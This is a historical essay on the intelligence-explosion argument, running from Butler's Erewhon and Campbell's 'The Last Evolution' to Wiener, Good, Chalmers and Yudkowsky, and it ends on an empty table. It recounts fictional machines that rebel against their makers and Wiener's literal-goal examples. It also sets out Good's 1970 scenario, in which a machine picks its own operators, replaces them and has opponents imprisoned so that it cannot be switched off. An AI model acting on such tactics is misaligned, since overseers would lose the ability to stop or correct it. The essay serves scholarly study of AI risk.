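In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that destroyed its machines centuries ago, after a professor warned that they would supplant the human race. Three chapters present the professor's book. He answers the objection that no machine makes a copy of itself by pointing out that other machines have systematically produced nearly every machine in existence. He argues that a group can reproduce together, and compares a complicated machine to "a city or society". A flower that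 needs a bee to carry its pollen still reproduces, as machines do with the help of people. An ant colony multiplies although most of its ants never breed. In the same way, the lathes, drills and furnaces of an engineering works can together produce replacements for every machine in the building, even though none of them can copy itself.

*Erewhon* also explains more fully why people would allow this. Machines are profitable, so people spend an "incalculable amount of labour and time and thought" on making them breed better. This is the closest Butler came to describing a self-improvement loop in machinery, in which better equipment for making machines helps produce the next generation of equipment, although people still do all the inventing. The professor complains that machines have preyed on "man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests", but the process requires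 only that buyers prefer more useful machines, not that machines want anything. Nobody decides to hand over power, so there is no obvious moment to refuse. Meanwhile, because machines make strong and weak people equally capable, natural selection stops favouring the strong and the human body degenerates.

Butler worked out in detail how machines might come to dominate people, but his writings don't show that he expected it to happen. Some reviewers took the chapters on machines in *Erewhon* for an attempt to make Darwin look absurd. In the preface to the second edition, Butler denied this and professed the deepest admiration for Darwin. He described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" aimed at a different book, which he declined to name. *Babbage Meets Darwin* nevertheless treats the professor's argument as Butler's own thinking, because it grew out of his earlier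 articles. That is hard to reconcile with the preface, and the earlier articles contradict one another. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both cited Butler in the following century, and Wiener wrote of "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler".

### What Marshall, Eliot and Čapek added

Butler's machines improve only because people choose among them, but Alfred Marshall (1842–1924), later one of the founders of modern economics, described a machine that could improve without such selection. Around 1867 he read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a Cambridge discussion club, to explore how much of the mind's activity a purely physical device could reproduce. His imaginary machine senses its surroundings and acts on them. It contains many wheels, and whenever two happen to turn together, the machine links them with a loose band. Each repetition tightens the band until one wheel turns the other. In this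 way the machine learns to associate things that occur together. It also learns from the good or bad results of its actions.

Marshall then supposed that the machine could make others like itself, with small accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and stay active longest, so natural selection would operate "in full". He also suggested that a very powerful machine, holding an enormous number of associations at once, might "discover laws that we have not yet attained to" and dig its own coal where nobody knew there was any. He was describing a machine that exceeded people at science, 98 years before Good's article. But Marshall did not have the machine apply its discoveries to the design of its offspring, which still varied by accident. The paper could not have influenced later writers much, because it remained unpublished until 1994.

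The novelist George Eliot took up the same theme in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). The narrator's cheerful friend Trost promises that machinery will soon do all the unpleasant work. The narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves, and that put unskilled workers out of a job first and the most highly skilled last. Trost answers that the machines are "the slaves of our race". Butler suspected Eliot of copying *Erewhon*, but she could have reached these ideas by herself, since she knew Darwin and had read *On the Origin of Species* within days of its publication.

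Eliot's own contribution concerns consciousness. Her narrator wonders whether it helps a species at all or is only an "idle parasite" on the processes that do the work. If so, machines without it would have an advantage, and the planet might fill with beings that carry out changes as intricate as human language while feeling nothing. Eliot imagined "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions", with no one there even to enjoy the silence. Chalmers also separated intelligence from consciousness when he measured a machine's intelligence by its behaviour alone. Monti (2024), in *Automated Futures in Early English Science Fiction*, reads the chapter mainly as satire on Eliot's own time, with Trost representing the comfortable optimism of the middle class.

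In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and first performed the next year, the robots are biochemical imitations of people, and they do most of the work in the factory that manufactures them. They therefore reproduce collectively, much as the machines in *Erewhon* do, but they cannot do it independently because the formula for their living material exists only in a document that the founder locked in a safe. Taylor and Dorin compare this document to the robots' DNA. After the robots revolt and surround the factory, it is the only thing the people inside have to bargain with. People have some control as long as they alone hold the formula, but they would lose that control if the robots could work it out themselves. People also caused the change that leads to the revolt, when a scientist at the factory experimented with giving robots pain and irritability.

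### From selection to design

In selection, people or chance produce variants, the variants go into use, and the better ones get copied. Nobody needs to understand why they are better. A designer does part of this selection in advance by predicting which of many possible machines would work well and building only that one. This can save a lot of time, but it requires understanding how machines work.

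The difference affects how fast machines improve. If a fixed number of equally skilled people invent and choose machines, as in Butler's 1863 letter, better machines do not make these people better at inventing, so progress continues at the same pace. In the equation d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ, with *X* now measuring the quality of machines, φ is 0. The improved tools in *Erewhon* raise φ somewhat, since they make the next tools easier to build. Once machines design machines, every gain in their ability also makes them better at designing the next one. That raises φ further, but not necessarily above 1, which hyperbolic growth requires.

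A natural objection is that a machine cannot produce anything more complex than itself. The American author Wilford Hall wrote in 1891 that no inventor expects a machine "to evolve other inventions even still more complex than itself", and used this to argue that life needed a divine creator. John von Neumann answered the objection about fifty years later with his work on automata. In the meantime, several fiction writers ignored it.

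In *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), the Hungarian writer Frigyes Karinthy described a planet where groups of six or seven machines build each new machine together. They inspect every part before assembly, so faults never reach the finished machine and there is no need for selection afterward. However, the new machines are only equal to their makers. In "The Metal Giants" (1926), the American writer Edmond Hamilton came closer to describing a machine that designs other machines. A professor's artificial brain escapes and builds giant robots, deliberately making them too weak to rebel against it as it had rebelled against the professor. Hamilton had noticed that a machine designer may also have trouble controlling what it makes. This gives it a reason not to start an intelligence explosion, since a more intelligent successor might be more dangerous to it.

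The British writer S. Fowler Wright dropped this restriction in "Automata", a story in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in 1929. Wright imagined technology continuing to accelerate into the distant future, when machines no longer need people to service them. They reproduce, then design their own offspring, and humanity dies out. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, the story presents this as the next stage of evolution, which only a war that destroyed the world's machinery could have prevented. Butler had wanted people to start such a war while they still could.

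It is risky to claim that any of these writers came first. The first edition of Taylor and Dorin's book (2020) named "Automata" as perhaps the earliest pulp-magazine story about machines that reproduce. The *Afterword* then added Hamilton's story from three years earlier, Karinthy's novel and Etzler's scheme. Taylor and Dorin also searched mainly in English.

### "The Last Evolution", step by step

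The American writer John W. Campbell was in his early twenties when *Amazing Stories* printed *The Last Evolution* in August 1932. The story (Campbell, 1932) follows several successive generations of machines that design machines, so readers can check how the process works.

The story opens in the year 2538. Machines do all productive work, and the human population has fallen from almost ten billion to two million. Most people spend their time on sport and pleasure, but a few still do research alongside the machines. A machine can work out every consequence of a handful of facts and always reaches the right answer eventually, while people can leap to a vague idea of the answer without knowing how they got there.

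Then aliens called the Outsiders attack the earth. Their green rays burn out the nerves of every living thing but leave machines unharmed. Earth's machines destroy the first hundred ships, then learn that almost ten thousand more are a few days away. In that time they must find a defence against the rays and learn to release energy by annihilating matter, as the Outsiders do. Researchers have been trying and failing to do this for six centuries.

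Nearly all the science-machines help build a new one, F-1, to solve these problems. They fill its memory with everything they know, so one mind holds physics, chemistry, biology and all the other sciences. They also give it a new kind of mechanism for combining thoughts. Its successors follow quickly.

| Machine | Maker | Time taken | What is new about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 | The science-machines together | One day | All scientific knowledge in one mind, and a new way of combining thoughts |
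| F-2 | F-1 | Not stated | Runs on annihilated matter; memory without limit |
| C-R-U-1 | F-2 | Not stated | Coordinates other machines instead of doing research |
| White sphere | F-2 | Half an hour, after several hours building a power plant | Consists of energy, with no material body |
| Golden sphere | F-2, joined by C-R-U-1 | By the next sunrise | Also consists of energy; can grow; obeys no one but protects its makers |

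F-1 burns out its generators making F-2. F-2 could repair them but judges that this is "not worth it" because its own type is better. It takes F-1 apart while the science-machines watch, and nobody objects.

The machines fight to save humanity, but they lose the war even with F-2's help. Under C-R-U-1's direction they build thousands of small fighting ships within hours. These ships copy the Outsiders' ray and use it to kill the crews of dozens of enemy ships, until the Outsiders raise a screen that blocks it. F-2's mind is far beyond any human's, but it had made the ordinary scientific mistake of believing that no such screen could exist. More than 9,600 alien ships get through and kill all life on earth except two scientists, Roal and Trest, whom F-2 shields after discovering the screen too late to save anyone else.

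In its next project, F-2 builds a power plant nearly 500 feet high and succeeds in using it to create a small white sphere of pure energy. The sphere tells F-2 that things made of matter are inefficient and that it can exist quite alone, then opens fire. F-2 dodges and destroys it with a stronger beam from the power plant. The next sphere, a golden one, is friendly. It doubles in size, flies out to the alien fleet, turns the flagship inside out and back again to prove its power, and sends the Outsiders home without killing any.

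### What people contribute, and why the machines change faster

Roal supplies an idea at each of the main turning points. He first realises that the Outsiders intend to invade. The machines have trouble believing him, because they were built to cooperate and cannot see why anyone would destroy others to take what they have. F-1 then asks for Roal's thoughts on energy. Roal wonders why the electron in a hydrogen atom never falls into the proton, and guesses that the forces between them might bend space until the pair is in a new space. F-1 finds no chain of logic that leads to this idea, but working backwards from it shows that it is correct. Finally, Roal imagines a machine made of "pure, living force", and F-2 goes out to build what he has hinted at.

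Campbell's loop therefore still includes people. The machines do the reasoning and the building, but each great advance begins with a human guess. If machines needed such guesses, progress would slow or stop once people were gone. The story fits this reading, whether or not Campbell intended it. F-2 is writing about 125,000 years later, when the beings of force number countless millions and are "eternal, and omniscient", and it mentions no further improvement. The title also implies that this evolution was the last, and the intervals in the table don't keep shrinking. Campbell described rapid improvement that levels off at a very high point rather than accelerating indefinitely.

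The story gives several reasons why the machines change so much faster than living things. Roal says that people need thousands of years to alter themselves, while a machine can do so overnight. He has just watched a science-machine turn soil into the materials for a new shield and fit the shield to its own body. Machines can also pass on what they have learned, and F-2 begins with the memories of every science-machine. Condorcet had hoped in vain for this kind of inheritance in people, but a builder can copy one machine's knowledge into another.

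Roal also explains why life had to come first. Simple chemicals might combine by accident into something that maintains itself and multiplies, but a machine able to build a duplicate of itself is too complicated to arise that way, so an intelligent creature had to make it. Now that mankind has done this, Roal says, it is a parasite that would hold the machines back. This last step is a judgement about value, and none of the facts about speed support it, because a machine may change faster than a person without being worth more.

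Campbell made his machines this fast by removing the usual obstacles. F-1 turns air into any material it needs and welds the parts together with beams of force, so it never waits for a mine, a factory or a delivery. It rarely waits for experiments either, because in this world a machine can deduce the whole universe from any three facts. F-2 tests its copy of the ray on a single guinea pig. Yudkowsky's later argument about ever shorter doublings leaves out the same obstacles. Machines as intelligent as F-2 might still take years to build a successor if they had to dig their own ore and run long experiments.

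The story is vaguest about control. F-2 survives the white sphere because it has kept command of the power plant, which is stronger than the sphere. This precaution makes sense, but it would not work against the golden sphere, which is far more powerful than F-2 and helps only because it is kind. Campbell doesn't explain what F-2 did differently the second time, and the golden sphere remarks that F-2 came near to "destroying all things". A reader in 1932 could learn from this that a machine designer might fail to control its own successor, but not how to prevent it.

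### "The Machine" (1935)

Three years later, Campbell returned to self-improving machines in "The Machine", published under the pen name Don A. Stuart. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, the story describes a human-like race on another planet that builds a thinking machine and tells it to make better versions of itself. The machine does this as its assigned task, not in response to an invasion, which brings the story closer than "The Last Evolution" to the process that Good later described.

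Because the resulting machine meets all of their basic needs, the people become less intelligent and less civil, forget how to look after themselves and worship it as a god. The machine concludes that its presence is harming them and leaves the planet so that they can learn to live independently again.

Here the danger comes from a machine that works as intended. It harms nobody on purpose, but the people who built it can no longer do without it. E. M. Forster had told a similar story in "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live underground in the care of a global machine until its repair system breaks down and their civilisation collapses. Campbell's people are luckier, because their machine notices the damage and leaves. But they have no part in that decision and could neither have forced nor prevented it, so they had lost control of the machine well before it left.

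### What fiction can establish

Campbell's two stories show the limits of fiction as evidence. Both begin with machines that design better machines. In one, the machines outlive a race that died in a war, and in the other, the race survives but decays. Campbell chose these outcomes, which don't follow from the mechanism, and he could have made the golden sphere as hostile as the white one by changing a few lines. We can learn something about what writers and editors found interesting by counting such stories, but not how often self-improving machines would turn out well.

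Stories can still be useful before anyone has evidence. To tell one, a writer has to decide who builds the next machine, what it knows, where its materials come from and what the people are doing meanwhile. Readers can then look for the step the outcome depends on. In "The Last Evolution" that step is instant manufacture, and in *R.U.R.* it is the locked safe. A general statement that machines will surpass people doesn't give readers these details to examine. A story can also show that two things are separable, at least in thought, as Eliot did with intelligence and consciousness. But a coherent story doesn't make its mechanism likely, because the mechanism may require conditions that never occur.

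Satire is harder to use, since its real subject may be the present. Monti argues that Victorian fiction about machines was better at changing how readers saw their own world than at predicting the future. When the professor in *Erewhon* asks how many people spend their lives tending machines from the cradle to the grave, he is describing factory workers in 1872, and his question is fair whether or not machines ever rule people. Jonathan Swift had similarly invented a machine that composes books on every subject in *Gulliver's Travels* to ridicule scholars who hoped to reduce knowledge to mechanical rules. Charles Babbage, the designer of early mechanical calculators, replied in 1832 that machinery had since been made to do arithmetic instead of poetry.

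Good treated the fiction with more respect than Babbage had. In 1965 he found it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom noted that machines could design better machines.

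## Turing, Wiener and Good state the argument as science, 1951–1965

Good had been making the point in nonfiction since 1951. To support the sentence about an intelligence explosion, his 1965 article cites his own 1951 book review, 1959 report and 1962 essay. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener drew related conclusions in the same period. Unlike Butler and Campbell, who had to imagine their machines, these three could start from existing electronic computers and, by 1959, from a program that had learned to beat its own programmer.

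### Turing's radio talk, 1951

Turing gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) as a talk on *The '51 Society*, a programme from the BBC's Manchester studio in which a panel discussed each guest's talk. The regular panellists included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Turing proposed to build a fairly simple machine and educate it. The machine would store its experiences and consult them in similar situations, and a teacher would give it pleasure and pain signals to show how well it was doing.

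Turing thought that if this worked, the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

A machine that never dies avoids Condorcet's problem because it does not have to catch up with an earlier generation's knowledge. That is a good reason to expect learning machines to overtake people eventually, but not to expect their progress to speed up, and Turing did not describe machines that design better machines. He also gave no argument for the loss of control beyond the reference to Butler, whose professor in *Erewhon* had argued that people would keep making machines more powerful because they profited from it.

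### Von Neumann's automata and the word "singularity"

John von Neumann came closer to the idea of machines that improve machines. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes two of his lectures about automata, machines that run by themselves. In 1948 he observed that simple automata can produce only automata less complicated than themselves, but that above a certain level of complexity they could reproduce or "even construct higher entities". In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he called this level a "critical size". Above it, construction could become "explosive", with each automaton making others more complex and capable than itself.

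Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing automaton shows how a machine could build one more complex than itself. One part reads a set of instructions and builds whatever they describe. Another part copies the instructions and puts the copy into the new machine. The instructions can describe a machine more complex than the builder, so Wilford Hall was wrong to think that a machine could never produce one. Von Neumann did not show that machines could work out which more complex machines to build, but he allowed for accidental changes to the instructions, like mutations in genes, which would lead to improvement by selection.

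The remark about an "essential singularity" is weaker evidence of what von Neumann thought. Stanislaw Ulam published it in 1958, the year after von Neumann died, in a one-sentence summary of their conversation that mentions neither computers nor automata. Vinge writes that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", and Burden and colleagues also credit him with the word, but it could equally well be Ulam's.

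### Wiener on speed and purpose, 1960

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that although people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, the machine may finish its task before they do. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall too late to stop the car. He was answering the many people who dismissed Butler's predictions because they thought they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. They had concluded this from a belief that Wiener attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in.

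Wiener's main evidence was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). It scored each possible move with a weighted sum of factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. From time to time it stopped playing and searched the record of past games for the weights that correlated best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers.

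That conclusion is too strong, because the programmer could still turn off the computer even though he could no longer predict the program's moves or beat it. Wiener's better argument was that stopping a machine takes information as well as a switch. Patients with locomotor ataxia have sound muscles but cannot stand, because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, a factory owner who sets an automatic plant to make as many bottles as possible can halt it at any time, but he may go bankrupt because he learns six months late that nobody is buying bottles.

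The bottle factory does exactly what the owner asked for. Wiener compared this with stories in which magic grants wishes literally, such as W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they had better check that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want and not just something that looks like it. He worried particularly about learning machines that might one day decide when to launch missiles. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from the country's aims, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

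This warning applies to machines that act quickly and do things people cannot undo, even if the machines are no more intelligent than people. People could therefore lose control of machines even if Good was wrong about everything else. Wiener did not predict an intelligence explosion. He thought that for a long time the brain would remain better at some level of reasoning, even if that level kept rising.

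Wiener also argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. His example was the clever Greek slave who must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. The comparison is weaker than the rest of the article, because the slave had aims of his own before anyone bought him, whereas a machine may have only the aims that people give it.

### Samuel's refutation

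The programmer whom the machine had beaten was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who published a refutation in *Science* four months after Wiener's article appeared there. In its central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and produces nothing that people have not put into it, except when it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

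Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's argument did not depend on one. The bottle factory's owner instructed the plant to maximise output, and continuing to produce after sales had stopped was a subsidiary intention derived from that instruction. The trouble came entirely from following the instruction faithfully. Samuel's distinction implies that anyone who wants to prevent such accidents should examine what people ask for and what follows from it, rather than search the machine for malice.

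The claim that nothing new comes out of a machine also depends on what "new" means. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought that this cliché had "begun to wear thin". He gave the example of a computer proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof treats triangle AOB and its mirror image BOA as two triangles and shows that they match, whereas schoolbooks drew an extra line down the middle. Pappus of Alexandria had found the same proof some sixteen centuries earlier, so it was not new to mathematics. But according to Good, some computer proofs were better than any the programmers would have thought of, which would mean that people can give a machine rules without knowing everything that follows from them.

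Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears largely unjustified. He found Wiener's 1952 view much more sensible. Wiener had then seen no great harm in computers because they were far less complex than brains, and had said that any danger they posed came from human stupidity, not from a will of their own. Samuel agreed that the gap in complexity had narrowed by 1981, but he still endorsed the conclusion. His position is consistent if the danger lies only in human error, but it offers no reassurance about fast machines, because Wiener was also worried about human error in 1960.

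### Good's argument

In one paragraph near the end of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a report for IBM, Good (1959) wrote that once someone had designed a good enough machine, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, it could design a better one, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He was more concrete in 1962, writing that engineers would build a machine with the potential of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He called the resulting progress "explosive", meaning much faster than any science had ever made.

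The 1965 article contains the best-known version of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. Therefore, once an ultraintelligent machine exists, there will be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence will be left far behind.
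6. Therefore, the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good left the fourth step unstated. Part of the conclusion is true by definition, since a machine that far surpasses every person has already left human intelligence far behind, even if it never designs anything. The explosion does not follow so easily. If people build the best machine they can, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work. The same reasoning applies to its successor. Each machine would be better than the one before, but such a series can rise for ever without passing a fixed ceiling, like the average lifespan in Condorcet's example, which keeps approaching 80. Good's premises therefore do not support his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

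Good considered some obstacles, recalling a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Gradual improvement also reduces the worry in Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" that a machine might fear its own creations, if the machine expects to keep the same aims after each improvement.

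B. V. Bowden, a British computing expert, had raised a more practical objection on television in August 1962. He saw no point in building a machine with human intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Good had made a similar argument in 1962, when he said it would cost only slightly more to build a baby Newton than an ordinary baby.

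Human differences give this some support, because a brain like Newton's needs little or no extra material to grow. But Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far beyond any Newton, and no such mind existed from which to estimate the cost. He mentioned an estimate that whales have three times as many neurons as people, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent.

### Why Good expected it within the century

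Good's dates became more cautious. His 20-year estimate comes from a lecture he gave in December 1958, which IBM printed the following June. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive before the end of the century.

The 1958 lecture was about the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good was not especially impressed by the results so far. He noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and he listed the choice of a good name first among Rosenblatt's contributions. But he thought a machine might learn to recognise things without its builders first working out how to define them. This would let engineers copy the general structure of the brain without understanding it.

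Good had several reasons for expecting rapid progress. He estimated that within ten years electronic parts might be small, cheap and a million times as fast as neurons. He also thought engineers could improve on the blind, wasteful process by which evolution had produced the brain, because they could choose intelligently. In the 1962 essay, he added that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He concluded that the hardest part was to build a machine with the potential of a small lizard, and that getting from the lizard to a baby would mostly be a matter of expense.

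By 1965 Good had a more detailed picture. He expected that by about 1980 people and computers working closely together would achieve results impressive enough to attract large grants, and that large computers would by then run at a billion pulses per second. He thought speed alone would probably not be enough, because the five billion neurons of the human cortex work in parallel and each has thousands of connections. He therefore expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be "ultraparallel" and to contain a very large artificial neural network, whose neurons might be connected by tiny radio transmitters, he suggested. The machine would learn through reward and punishment, be highly skilled with language, and could use an ordinary computer and a large information store.

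Most of these reasons are about hardware and money, and they give little indication of how long it would take to find a design that learned well. Good acknowledged that he was offering no blueprint. His network would handle most of the problem of meaning by itself, "provided that the parameters are correctly chosen", but he could not estimate how long choosing them would take. The comparison with the lizard addresses the difficulty of design, but it assumes that a step evolution made quickly would also be easy for engineers.

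Good also took seriously the possibility that machine intelligence had a ceiling. In his 1962 essay, he wrote that computers might turn out to be merely "fantastically useful" for finding information, translating, and composing uninspired music and poetry. He suggested that a brain above a certain size, natural or artificial, might be impossible to organise, as some businesses are. He thought such a ceiling was unlikely. If there was one, he hoped that specially bred men and women would produce an explosion in the arts and sciences, and that they might then find a way to raise the ceiling for machines.

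### From a better designer to an explosion

Good gave no numbers for the step from better design to an intelligence explosion. Ray Solomonoff later turned a related idea into equations. A few simple cases show how much the size of each improvement affects whether an explosion follows.

If each machine designs a successor 50% more able than itself, ability after ten generations is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 times its starting level, and it keeps growing without limit. If the first gain is 50% but each later gain is half the one before (25%, 12.5% and so on), ability reaches 1.5 times its starting level after one generation, 1.88 after two and 2.11 after three. It never passes about 2.4. Every machine in this second series is better than its designer, as Good's argument requires, but the gains shrink too quickly to produce an explosion.

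In one intermediate case, where the gains are one-half, one-third, one-quarter and so on, ability has no ceiling, but it reaches only 6 times its starting level after ten generations and 58 times after 114.

The pace of improvement also depends on how long each design takes. Suppose that the gains stay at 50%, that the first design takes a year, and that a machine with twice the ability works twice as fast. The second design then takes two-thirds of a year, the third takes four-ninths, and so on. These times add up to three years, so infinitely many generations would fit into that period. The twentieth design would take about four hours. If each new machine also needed a fixed six months of construction and testing, the first ten generations would take about eight years. Ability would still grow exponentially after that, doubling about every ten months.

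This calculation assumes that every design problem is as easy as the last, but a very good machine might be harder to improve than a mediocre one. The next table keeps the gain at 50% per generation and leaves out construction time, but makes each design problem harder than the one before.

| Extra work in each design, compared with the last | Time for ten generations | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
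| None | 2.9 years | All later generations fit into the next three weeks |
| 20% more | 4.5 years | All later generations fit into the next seven months |
| 50% more | 10 years | Each generation takes one year |
| 100% more | 50 years | Each generation takes a third longer than the last |

Ability is 58 times its starting level after ten generations in every row. If the problems get harder more slowly than the designers get better, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If they get harder at the same rate, growth is exponential, and if they get harder more quickly, growth slows. Good's argument does not settle which case is right, because he claimed only that the designers improve.

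### The objection, and the replies of Chalmers and Yudkowsky

Critics can object to Good's argument at two points. Greater general intelligence may not bring a matching increase in the ability to design machines, just as a chess program can get much better at chess without getting any better at writing chess programs. Even if design ability does increase, its returns may diminish. An editor of the book that contained Good's 1962 essay raised a version of this second objection in a note, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so hard that even an excellent artificial intelligence would make little progress for a very long time. His example, psychical research, is a poor one because there may be nothing to discover, but the general point is reasonable.

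Chalmers accepts that the argument needs an assumption about proportion. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes Chalmers's later wording: within a certain class of systems, an increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. This assumption holds in the example where every generation gains 50%, but not in the one where the gains halve each time.

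In reply to the worry about general intelligence, Chalmers argued that the explosion needs only an ability that helps a system create others with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about. It does not depend on any single quantity called intelligence. A machine that was excellent at programming and poor at everything else might therefore be enough to start the process, if better programs led to better science. This makes the argument easier to test, because a critic does not have to define intelligence before asking whether progress in programming carries over to other fields.

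On diminishing returns, Chalmers argued that small differences in ability can make large differences to what someone designs. Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing nearly as important. Chalmers thought a 10% increase in the relevant abilities might therefore lead to breakthroughs that allow a larger increase in the next generation. He added that even if intelligence soon levelled off, much faster thinking could produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

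The example of Turing is less persuasive than it looks, because the computer depended on many other mathematicians and engineers, and someone else would probably have invented it soon afterwards. The gap between Turing and an average person may therefore be better evidence of who gets to a discovery first than of how many discoveries a slightly better mind would add. The point about speed is stronger, although it applies only to work that does not have to wait for factories or experiments.

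Yudkowsky compared the question to a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces is called *k*. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. The first reactor ran in Chicago in 1942 with *k* at 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control because a few of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the example only to show that a small difference in returns, or in how quickly they arrive, can determine whether a process dies out or runs away.

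He set out the case for each outcome. On the pessimistic view, many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step of improvement. Suppose the improvement equals the logarithm of the work, so that 1,000 units of work yield 3 units of improvement. If a machine adds those 3 units to its next effort, it improves by 3.001, and the process has practically stopped. On an intermediate view, which Yudkowsky attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, machines would join a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Growth would speed up, but no single machine would get far ahead of everyone else.

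Yudkowsky favoured the explosive case. He replied to the argument from diminishing returns that evolution had not met them on the way to human intelligence, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He added that people have used their discoveries to improve their tools but have never been able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons with them. A machine could do the equivalent, so he expected it to progress much faster than humans have.

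The second of these points explains why human history may be a poor guide. The evidence from evolution is harder to use, and Yudkowsky called his own short statement of it "incredibly oversimplified". Like Good's lizard, it shows how long natural selection took to make certain improvements. But natural selection does not design anything, so this cannot show how hard the next improvements would be for engineers. The evidence also stops at human intelligence, where Good's explosion is supposed to begin.

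### Docility, and Good's later pessimism

In the last step of Good's argument, people learn how to control the machine by asking it, but they can trust its answer only if it is already docile. They therefore need some other way to make it docile. In 1959 Good proposed giving the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He thought that whether the result was a Utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on this aim. Wiener's bottle factory example shows why this is not enough by itself, since people may give a machine an aim that sounds right and still dislike what it does.

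Good also worried about how much time people would have to prepare. He suspected that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size". In that case, the world would go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many extremely good ones. He thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would produce useful but limited machines sooner and give people longer to adapt.

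Good's main argument for building an ultraintelligent machine was its potential value. One economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a keynes to build one. On those figures, the investment would pay even if it had only a one in a billion chance of success.

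But Good also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do enormous harm instead of bringing enormous benefit. If the possible loss is as large as the possible gain, the cost of the machine hardly matters, and the project is worthwhile only if a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. Good opened the article by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early, but he did not explain why he thought a good outcome was more likely.

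By 1970 Good was writing about control in more detail. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a passage from that year in which he rejected the idea that people could simply switch off the power. The machine, he wrote, could recommend its own operators and choose well-paid older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and eventually have those opponents imprisoned or executed. At each stage people would be following advice that seemed sensible. Good concluded that people should watch the motivation of machines as they watch that of politicians, and called for an association to study the problem.

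The evidence for Good's later pessimism comes from *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. In 1998 Good wrote a short autobiography, in the third person, for an award from the computing society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but his assistant Leslie Pendleton kept a copy and later gave it to Barrat. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good recalls his opening sentence about the survival of man and says he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings.

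The evidence is a single document, but it gives Good's own words and a reason for the change. In 1962 he imagined that if America and Russia each built a machine, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge, perhaps leading to world government. By 1998 he thought the same rivalry was why nobody would stop in time.

### Who read whom

Some of the links between these authors are well documented, because they named one another.

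| Reader | Earlier author | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
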